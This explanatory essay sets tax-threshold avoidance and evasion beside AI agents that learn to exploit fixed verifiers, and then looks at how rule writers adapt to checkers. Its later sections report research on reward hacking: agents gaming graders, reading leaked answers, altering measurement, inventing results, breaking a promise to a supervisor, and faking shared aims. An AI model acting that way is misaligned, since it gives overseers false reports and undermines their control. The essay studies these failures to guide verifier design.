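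The 60% line did not change. In 2018 the car-parts maker Dana announced a merger that would have moved its headquarters to Britain and left its US shareholders with less than 60% of the combined company. The Treasury's fix also set a new line at three years, and a foreign company can wait that long after one American acquisition before agreeing to the next. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed treating a company as American if former US shareholders owned more than 50% of it, or if its management and control were in the United States.

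### Counting people at the line

Schemes like these show how people avoid a threshold, but they reveal little about how many do. Economists can investigate this by comparing the number of people just below the threshold with the number just above it. If nobody responded to the threshold, the two numbers would be about equal, so a cluster on the side with the lower tax suggests that some people have moved there.

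Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, applied this idea to Pakistan, where entering a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's entire income. In most countries, the higher rate applies only to income above the line. A self-employed person in Pakistan who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed another 12,500 in tax. Someone earning 505,000 would have kept more after tax by earning 5,000 less.

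An earlier version of the study appears in Waseem's *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013). It uses about 4 million tax returns, covering everyone who filed for 2006 to 2009. For each threshold, Kleven and Waseem fitted a smooth curve to the number of people at each income, leaving out incomes near the threshold. The curve estimates how many people would have had those incomes without the threshold.

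Round numbers complicated the count. The thresholds were round numbers, and many people report round incomes, such as 300,000 rupees, because they keep poor records. The researchers therefore studied separately the roughly 40% of self-employed filers who didn't report in multiples of 1,000. They also compared the thresholds with similar round numbers where the tax rate didn't change.

Among self-employed people who didn't report round-number incomes, the number of extra filers just below the four higher thresholds was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a single 500-rupee band. But 51% to 86% of those expected in the range just above a threshold, where they could have kept more money by earning less, were still there.

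This second measurement allows an estimate of how large the cluster would be if everyone knew about the line and could easily adjust. If *b* is the observed cluster and *a* is the share of people who don't respond, the cluster would grow to *b* / (1 − *a*). With three-quarters of people unresponsive, it would be four times as large. The estimate assumes that people farther above the line are equally likely to be unresponsive. A threshold may therefore look fairly harmless in the data because many people don't know about it or can't easily adjust, and this may change.

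*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to think the usual counts are too low. The paper models people who can choose only among a limited number of incomes, for example because jobs and contracts come in fixed sizes. Some aim for the line but can only get near it. In simulations, the standard method, which looks for a sharp cluster, underestimated by as much as half how strongly people respond to tax rates.

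### Learning where the line is

The Pakistani thresholds for self-employed people stayed the same in rupees for all four years. During that time, more people reported incomes just below a threshold, and somewhat fewer remained in the losing ranges. The change was larger among people who filed every year and so gained experience. Almost everyone who started in a losing range had left it within three years, but others took their place.

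Misunderstanding probably explains part of this. About 15% to 30% of filers in the losing ranges had calculated a tax bill that didn't match their own reported income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the thresholds. Inflation of 8% to 20% a year also pushed people's incomes across the thresholds, whether or not they had learned anything. The comparison would be more convincing if some people had faced the same tax schedule but known less about it.

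Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013) found such a comparison in the United States, in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods…*. The earned income tax credit (EITC) tops up the income of low earners, especially parents. In 2009 a parent of two received 40 cents for each dollar earned up to $12,570, for a maximum credit of $5,028. Earning more brought no extra credit, and above a higher income level the credit shrank. A self-employed parent of two who wanted the largest refund would therefore report about $12,570, and might overstate their income to reach it.

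The schedule was the same across the country, but the number of self-employed people who reported the ideal income varied greatly by area. Chetty and colleagues used this number to measure how much people in each area knew about the credit. In tax records from 1996 onward, this clustering was at first concentrated in a few areas, but by 2009 it had spread across much of the country.

People who moved to an area with more clustering became more likely to report the ideal income, but those who moved to an area with less clustering did not stop reporting it. This is consistent with people learning about the schedule from neighbors or local tax preparers and then remembering it. If they were only copying local habits, both kinds of move should have changed what they reported.

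### Changes in conduct and changes on paper

A person can get below a threshold by earning less, by giving the same income a different legal form, or by lying about it. All three produce the same cluster of incomes just below the threshold in a tax authority's records, but their effects differ. Someone who turns down work produces less, while someone who hides income produces as much as before and leaves others to pay more.

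For the EITC, Chetty and colleagues found both kinds of response. The clustering among self-employed people was largely misreporting. Wages are harder to invent because employers report them separately, so the researchers also looked at the wages of first-time parents, who had just become eligible for a much larger credit. In areas where people knew the credit schedule well, these wages moved toward the amounts that bring larger credits, compared with wages elsewhere. These parents had probably changed how much they worked.

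*Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) studies a tax on Pakistani companies. Most owed the greater of 35% of their profit and 0.5% of their turnover (total sales). The two amounts are equal when profit is about 1.43% of turnover, since 35% of 1.43% is about 0.5%.

Suppose a firm has sales of 100 million rupees and a profit of 5 million, on which it owes 1.75 million in tax. If it invents enough costs to report a profit of only 1.43 million, it pays 0.5 million. Inventing more costs saves nothing, because the turnover tax sets a minimum. A dishonest firm therefore has a reason to stop at a reported profit of 1.43% of sales, and many firms reported profits close to that figure.

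An earlier version of this study, also in Waseem's thesis, shows that the cluster changed with the law. It disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the minimum tax. In 2010 the government doubled the tax rate on turnover to 1%, which moved the meeting point to 2.86%, and a smaller cluster appeared there.

Honest firms had little reason to change what they produced at the meeting point, because a tax of 0.5% of sales is small. For real changes in production alone to explain the original cluster, firms' output would have had to change by about 133% for every 1% change in what they kept from each extra sale, which isn't believable. Best and colleagues conclude that most of the cluster was evasion, and that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60% to 70% of corporate income.

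Separate evidence comes from Pakistan, which in June 2010 raised the tax on most partnerships for a tax year that was almost over. The partnerships had already earned nearly all of that year's income, so they could do little except report it differently. The number reporting taxable earnings fell by 41% for that year. About 55% of the owners whose partnerships disappeared from the records reported income as sole proprietors, whom the increase didn't affect. Some may really have reorganized their businesses, but that didn't change the work they had done during the year.

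Inversions and mixing bowls don't clearly belong to either group. The companies and partners actually sign the contracts, transfer the property and report what they have done, but the same people still run the business in the same places. After 2004, however, a company without substantial business in its new home country had to combine with a real foreign business to invert, which is a much larger change than setting up an office in Bermuda. The law may therefore have encouraged some mergers that made little commercial sense.

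### What bright lines still do well

Most people don't try to get around tax thresholds, and a clear threshold makes it easy for them to work out what they owe. The rule on marital status would be hard to improve. If a tax office tried to judge how far each couple had lived as married during the year, it would spend a lot of money to catch a few sham divorces.

A line also works better when taxpayers can't easily change the number it uses. In Pakistan, where employers report most wages to the tax authority, the clusters of wage earners below the thresholds were only 0.3 to 0.8 times the expected number in an income band, well below the figures for self-employed people. This is partly because wage earners faced smaller tax steps. They also had less freedom to adjust, since about 90% of those expected in the losing ranges were still there.

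The Pakistani turnover tax is itself a crude bright line, but governments adopted such taxes because firms find it harder to hide sales than to invent costs. Taxing only sales is unfair to some honest firms. A shop that sells 100 million rupees' worth of goods and really makes no profit owes 500,000 rupees, the same as a shop with equal sales that has hidden its profit.

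## How do AI agents learn what a fixed checker misses?

An AI agent can find the gaps in a checker through training, without knowing that the checker exists, whereas taxpayers learn the limits of tax rules from statutes, advisers and neighbors. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scoring program, or verifier, might run the agent's code against a set of tests or use another AI model to grade an essay. Training depends only on the verifier's score, called the proxy reward, and not on the true reward, which is the score the work deserves.

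Researchers have known for years that an agent can earn a high score without doing the intended task. In a 2017 experiment, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions another robot from that year, which fooled the model that scored it by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

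### From a lucky pass to a habit

Suppose a verifier passes 1 wrong answer in 1,000. A single wrong answer will almost certainly fail. But if an agent gives 1,000 independent wrong answers, the chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. After 5,000 tries, it is above 99%.

Training then makes the answer that passed, and answers like it, more likely. If each round of training doubled the share of attempts that used the same trick, that share would grow from 1 in 1,000 to just over half in nine rounds. Real training is less regular, but the growth still compounds because training rewards false passes more often as the agent produces more of them.

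Task difficulty also matters. An agent that already solves a problem honestly in half of its attempts earns plenty of reward for honest work, so training reinforces that too. If the agent can't solve the problem at all, only false passes earn any reward.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

All this assumes that the trick will work again. Suppose two verifiers each pass 1 wrong answer in 1,000. One errs at random on each check, so a wrong answer that gets past it once has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so again, and training soon stops reinforcing it. The other always passes one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the agent's wrong answers. Both verifiers have a 63% chance of passing at least one of the agent's first 1,000 wrong answers, but only the second can train the agent to keep giving the kind of answer that passed.

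*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how random error in a proxy reward affects the true reward. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus unrelated noise, where the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with variances *V* and *W*. Then choosing an answer with a proxy reward one point higher raises the expected true reward by *V* / (*V* + *W*) points. If the two variances are equal, the expected gain is half a point. Random error of this kind weakens selection, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy.

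Their experiments turned out differently. Human grading is expensive, so Gao and colleagues let one large reward model, an AI model that predicts which answers people prefer, stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Then they generated *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As *n* grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose at first and later fell. It followed the curve

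*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the original model's usual output, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by *d* = α/β the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Simple random noise can't cause a fall, so the small models must have made errors of some other kind. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the pattern also appears in training methods that use no separate reward model.

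Choosing from more attempts can exploit what a checker misses, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, generated short computer programs at random and used two verifiers to pick the best one. One ran each program on eight test cases. The other checked only the program's length and which symbols it contained. A randomly chosen program scored 0.079 on average, where 1 is perfect. With 2,048 programs to choose from, the verifier that ran them picked programs that scored 0.831. The superficial verifier did best with about 512 programs. With 2,048, its picks scored only 0.104, because it had more chances to come across a bad program that looked good. In a larger set of tasks, however, the true score leveled off instead of falling.

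### When the true reward is known exactly

In most real tasks nobody can calculate the true reward, which makes random and repeatable errors hard to compare. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could calculate it. The task uses access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions depending on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all and work out which features determine each decision.

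The researchers trained a small language model to explain the decisions by citing features. An explanation earned a high true reward if it cited the features that mattered and no others. They then damaged the verifier in several ways, trained a copy of the model against each version for 150 steps, and also recorded the true reward.

One damaged verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision and did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in a late example it cited eight features when three would have been enough. On 96 unseen cases, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

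| Verifier used in training | True reward after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| AI judge | 0.865 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Ignores padding | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.641 |

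Where the table gives two numbers, the researchers ran the training twice.

Heavy random error did about as much harm as the blind spot. A 15% chance of error on each of ten features spoils about 80% of the scores, and it left the model worse than it began. But the noisy verifiers gave low scores, about 0.5 or less, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the verifier that ignored padding gave near-perfect scores.

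The verifier with a missing rule often scored explanations wrongly, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order, and training depends mostly on the ranking. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every attempt full marks. These identical scores didn't distinguish good attempts from bad, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models, software and hardware, ignoring padding lowered the true reward in all ten runs compared with exact scoring, although in three of them the loss was small enough to be chance. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against about 0.22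 in the original runs. The researchers tested several possible reasons for this difference, but none explained it, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Is any imperfect verifier safe to train against?

Skalse and colleagues gave a strict answer to this question. Call a complete way of behaving a policy, written π. Let *J*₁(π) be the average proxy reward it earns and *J*₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

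*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, some change of behavior raises the score and makes the work worse.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the proxy isn't hackable. The robot can neglect the kitchen, but it can never raise its score by doing work that is worth less in total to the owner.

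That safety disappears if the robot can clean a room on only some days. Suppose it cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day. Its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic on 60% of days, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 and the true reward falls to 0.6.

The main theorem generalizes this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it with its exact condition, that the set of available policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the agent can vary its behavior a little in any direction. A pair of rewards is then unhackable only if both rank all the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same reward. A verifier that is useful but simpler than the real goal will therefore always have some gap. But if the agent has only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable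 proxies generally exist.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed later. Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy is worse than the policy the developer started with. A proxy that leads to disappointing progress therefore doesn't count as hackable.

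### When false passes take over

Whether training goes wrong depends partly on what the agent does at the start. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze a fixed verifier that passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that pass and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. Training raises *p*, but the share of all answers that are correct, *p*(1 − *q*), can fall if *q* also rises. For example, if *p* rises from 60% to 70% while *q* rises from 30% to 45%, the share of correct answers drops from 42% to 38.5%.

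They model training as a smooth climb toward higher reward, and show that false passes take up a growing share of all passes exactly when

(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0.

Here *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N are the directions in which to adjust the agent's parameters to make correct answers, false passes and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The left-hand term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also pushes the agent toward false passes, and negative if it pushes the agent away from them. The other term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because common false passes contribute more to training than rare ones. Learning to prefer correct answers can therefore limit false passes while they are rare, but may fail to do so once they are common.

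In simulations, the outcome depended on what share of passes were false at the start. At 10%, the proxy reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the rest. After training, 99.4% of the answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the test deliberately severe by first teaching the model to produce false passes as often as correct answers. The result therefore shows how far training can spread a behavior the model already has, but doesn't measure how often agents discover one.

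A developer can't tell from the training record alone, however detailed it is, whether the answers that passed were right. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's decisions, and these would be the same either way. To find out, someone has to check some of the answers in another way.

Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training. For each audited false pass, the correction steers the agent away from answers of that kind, but omits any part of the change that would slow the rise in the pass rate. If the pass rate rises at the same pace with fewer false passes, more answers must be correct. After training, 97.2% of answers were correct when every passing answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were. The task suited the method because every prompt offered the same shortcut, so a partial audit was bound to catch many examples. The audits were also always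 right, unlike those of human reviewers.

### Weak and strong graders

Researchers built the flaws into most of these verifiers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead used AI graders that developers might really choose. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and the grader decided whether the answer covered each one.

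The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive older model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models served as an imperfect reference. On answers the model gave before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric points in medicine and 76% in science. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

During training, the researchers measured what share of the model's newly earned credits all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak grader's scores rose steeply, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. Before training, only about 10% of the weak grader's decisions in medicine had given credit wrongly, so its error rate on ordinary answers was a poor guide to what would happen once a model trained against it.

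The strong grader's results are the best evidence that an imperfect checker can be good enough. Its scores stayed close to the panel's throughout. The panel still rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, but the share didn't grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end, while the one trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

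Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the model mostly led the graders to make more of the same mistakes rather than new kinds.

Agents sometimes find stranger gaps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained against a checker that relied partly on an AI judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with complicated text, which led the judge to accept answers containing no useful information. The behavior stopped after the researchers added a check on message style.

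A strong grader also can't make up for a poor rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues had AI judges compare answers without the rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including information, so the grader could apply them correctly and still encourage worse answers. British employers who paid their staff in wine also used a gap in the rule itself.

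### What finished agents do

These experiments follow agents through training, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, but the models could also cheat, for example by reading answers left near the task files, changing how the program measured their work, or skipping required steps and inventing the results.

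Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek built R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%. The gap is consistent with reinforcement learning teaching agents to exploit verifiers, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. At each of the four companies, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates. Those models also tend to be more capable, so the pattern doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the cause.

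Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. Successful honest solutions now typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's cheating rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models that had never cheated did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. Those two increases are too small to mean much on their own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. In longer jobs, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first one that the agent couldn't check itself. Agents seem to take shortcuts more often when honest work is long or uncertain.

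Among the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient or that time was short. The reasoning rarely described the exploits as cheating.

Newer models have the same problem. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with known shortcuts planted in them. The agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and often recognized that their submissions were invalid. Instructions that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The 57.1% rate isn't comparable with Thaman's figure because *BAITBENCH* put an easy shortcut in every task.

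### Learning to please the grader

An agent that exploits one gap may have learned only that trick or something more general. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using the kind of coding tasks on which the company trains its own models. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to exploit these tasks also behaved badly in some unrelated tests, sometimes pretending to share its developers' aims and sometimes acting in ways that resembled sabotage.

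One remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable there. The reward then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so the model has less reason to learn to ignore what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the wider misconduct but doesn't reliably prevent it.

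Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training makes a model follow its grader rather than its developers. This is hard to test because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so the researchers invented a conflict between them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

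In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set those other authorities against one another, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them.

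Two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests gave similar results. On one style preference, switching what the grader supposedly favored changed the behavior of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points, and that of the version trained to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the effect grew from 2 points to 15. The tricks these models had learned never appeared in the documents, so the training had probably taught them something broader than the tricks.

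The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on some of them. The method also assumes that the invented documents changed only the model's beliefs about the grader and the other authorities.

If the result holds more widely, fixing a verifier's blind spot will help less than it seems to. An agent that knows only one trick loses it after the fix, but one that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can start looking for the next gap. This second kind of agent may also do well on a test of honesty. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

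## What do rule writers do once they know the checker?

Rule writers can study a fixed checker as closely as agents can. Once the owner of the refund shop knows that the program only compares one amount with one number, the owner writes a limit in dollars per call instead of "refund whatever is reasonable", which the program can't enforce. The hopeful case for keeping a checker fixed is that rule writers learn which wordings it will enforce and use them.

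US judges have made the same argument about statutes. After Barbara Finley's husband and two of her children died in a plane crash, she sued the federal government and tried to add the city of San Diego and an electricity company to the case. In *Finley v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to allow this because no statute clearly gave federal courts power over the extra defendants. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress must be able to "legislate against a background of clear interpretive rules", so that it knows what effect its words will have.

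Congress changed the law the next year in direct response to the Court, but the drafters misjudged how the Court would read the new text. The House committee wrote in its report that the bill would leave an older limit on class actions in place. In 2005, five of the nine justices held that the new text had removed that limit.

### What congressional drafters know

Scalia's argument depends on drafters knowing the canons, the Court's rules for reading statutes. Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff about the canons in 2011 and 2012 for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. Nearly all were lawyers who worked on drafting legislation, and they came from both parties and both chambers.

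| How judges read statutes | What the drafters reported |
|---|---|
| Unclear federal laws don't displace state law | About 80% knew this canon or a closely related one by name, and 65% of those said it played a role in their drafting |
| Every word adds something | 62% knew the canon, but 63% said it holds only sometimes or rarely |
| A word means the same thing in different statutes | 9% said drafters usually intend this when the statutes deal with unrelated subjects |
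| Dictionaries show what undefined words mean | More than half rarely or never used one when drafting |
| Unclear criminal laws favor the defendant | 35% of the 65 who had worked on criminal laws knew the canon by name |
| Certain results require especially clear wording | 6 of the 137 could name a real example |

Drafters often knew a canon of interpretation and ignored it, because judges weren't their only readers. They repeated themselves to be safe, or because a senator or lobbyist wanted to see a particular word. One bill already covered "medical service providers", but its drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. A court that assumes every word adds something may infer that hospitals are not medical service providers, and so exclude them from another section that mentions only medical service providers. The drafters probably wanted that section to cover hospitals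 too.

Nearly everyone aimed for consistent wording, but separate committees write different parts of a large bill and may hardly talk to each other, which stricter judges can't easily fix.

The canon about state law is better evidence for Scalia's view. Some drafters said it reminded them to settle the question in the text. Drafters had learned that judges care about the issue, but not how judges would rule on it. Only 6% of respondents predicted that courts would resolve an unclear provision in favor of state law, as the canon requires, and 12% predicted the opposite. Most thought the outcome would depend on other things, such as the court and the subject.

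Drafters may have little reason to learn more, since the Supreme Court is not a very consistent checker. Nina Mendelson's *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation* (2018) tracked more than 30 canons through the Court's first ten years under Chief Justice John Roberts. Some old canons had almost disappeared, and the justices had invented new ones. The justices declined to apply even the most widely used canons about 20% to 30% of the time, often for reasons a drafter could hardly have foreseen. If a provision relies on three canons and each independently has a 75% chance of applying, all three will apply only about 42% of the time.

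In the survey, 81% of the drafters said that more consistent courts would affect how they drafted. They were predicting their own behavior, but the result fits the idea that learning about a checker is worthwhile only if the knowledge lasts. The canon they knew best was the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Most of the drafters said they knew the doctrine and drafted with it in mind. But the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, so judges must now reach their own reading of statutes that Congress wrote while *Chevron* was in force.

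Evidence on how rule writers adapt is much thinner than evidence on agents. Researchers can follow taxpayers through millions of returns and AI agents through every step of training. For Congress, they have only this survey and an earlier one of 18 staff members. Gluck and Bressman relied on volunteers describing their own habits. The volunteers were older than a comparison group of congressional lawyers and had gone to higher-ranked law schools, so other drafters probably know less. Nobody interviewed the same people again after the Court had changed its methods, so the survey can't show whether drafters would have changed theirs in response.

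### Telling an AI writer what its check can read

AI systems allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can vary what a writer knows and measure the result. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write verifiers for tasks that nobody had yet attempted. Each benchmark fixed which records a verifier could read, such as a customer's conversation and the company's database before and after it. All the writers received technical instructions that named these records. Veritas added a header with instructions to base every check on the records, and to trust the database over the conversation wherever the database could settle the question.

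In one task, the agent had to verify a bank customer's identity. A writer without the header accepted a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave a date of birth. With Veritas, the writer required a new entry in the database's verification history. When the researchers removed that entry from an otherwise correct run, only the verifier written with Veritas detected that it was missing.

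Zhang and colleagues measured how well the verifiers agreed with the benchmarks' official ones, using

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. Removing the header lowered κ from 0.741 to 0.579 on a set of coding tasks, mainly because more attempts received no verdict at all. On customer-service tasks it fell from 0.787 to 0.726, but two runs of the same setup sometimes differed by that much. Knowing the checker therefore seems to help, at least in producing a check that runs.

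### Writing only what the checker can enforce

A rule writer who knows the checker well may stop asking for anything it can't enforce. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why this can do harm. When a job includes several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them, paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get higher scores but less attention to curiosity or clear writing.

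Take a job with one measured and one unmeasured task. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ the value of the same effort on the unmeasured one. Let *k* be the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit that the measured task gains. In their model, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Suppose the refund shop can measure how fast its agent works but not how carefully it judges claims. An extra unit of speed is worth $3, an extra unit of care is worth $8, and each extra unit of speed reduces care by half a unit. Each extra unit of speed then loses the shop $1 overall (3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1), so the shop shouldn't reward speed at all, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

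The argument assumes that the agent would do some careful work without a reward. This assumption is reasonable for many employees, but an AI agent that learns only from a score will keep working carefully only if the habit is left over from earlier training or happens to raise the score.

Holmström and Milgrom wrote about pay, but a person choosing what to put in a checked specification faces much the same problem. The medical rubrics in the last section, which mostly rewarded including information, are an example. Veritas offers a modest safeguard. If no available record can show whether an agent met a requirement, the writer must list the requirement as unchecked and not invent a substitute. Someone can then check it by hand, though the agent still gets no reward for meeting it.

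### Rules that constrain nobody

A specification can also pass its checker without ruling anything out. Suppose a programmer must prove that a program meets the requirement "if a list has more than ten items and fewer than five, sort it". No list fits both conditions, so every program meets the requirement, including one that does nothing. A proof checker would accept the proof because it is valid.

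Real checks have the same fault. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in which the correct response leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of them, the official verifier scored only the database, so an agent that did nothing received full marks.

A writer can also end up with such a rule by including only what is easy to check. In one task, an agent had to write software that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The AI system writing the verifier had recordings from a healthy plate but none from a damaged one, so it had no correct locations to compare answers with. OpenCode, a plain coding tool, wrote a verifier that checked only that each answer was a point on the plate. The task's placeholder program, which always answered "the center", passed.

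The writer using Veritas altered the healthy signals to imitate damage at three known points and required answers within 3 cm of them. The placeholder was 5.7 cm off and failed, while a real solution passed. The checker and the recordings hadn't changed, so a poor rule isn't always caused by the checker.

### Too strict or too lenient?

Verifiers written by AI models err mostly by rejecting good work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a verifier for each of 222 tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts, which included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Those written by the best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected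 94.6% of invalid ones.

The second set of figures is less impressive than it looks, because a verifier that rejects every attempt at its task catches every cheat but is useless. Such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues examined for nine models. On tasks that involved changing a database or similar records, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers stopped every attack but accepted only 23% of valid work.

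The checks are strict partly because writers add conditions that the task never imposed. In one shopping task, a verifier identified office items from a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions. Extra knowledge can make this worse. Veritas's drafting principles tell writers to keep each check as loose as they safely can. When Zhang and colleagues removed these principles but kept the other help, κ on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that plain OpenCode scored with no help.

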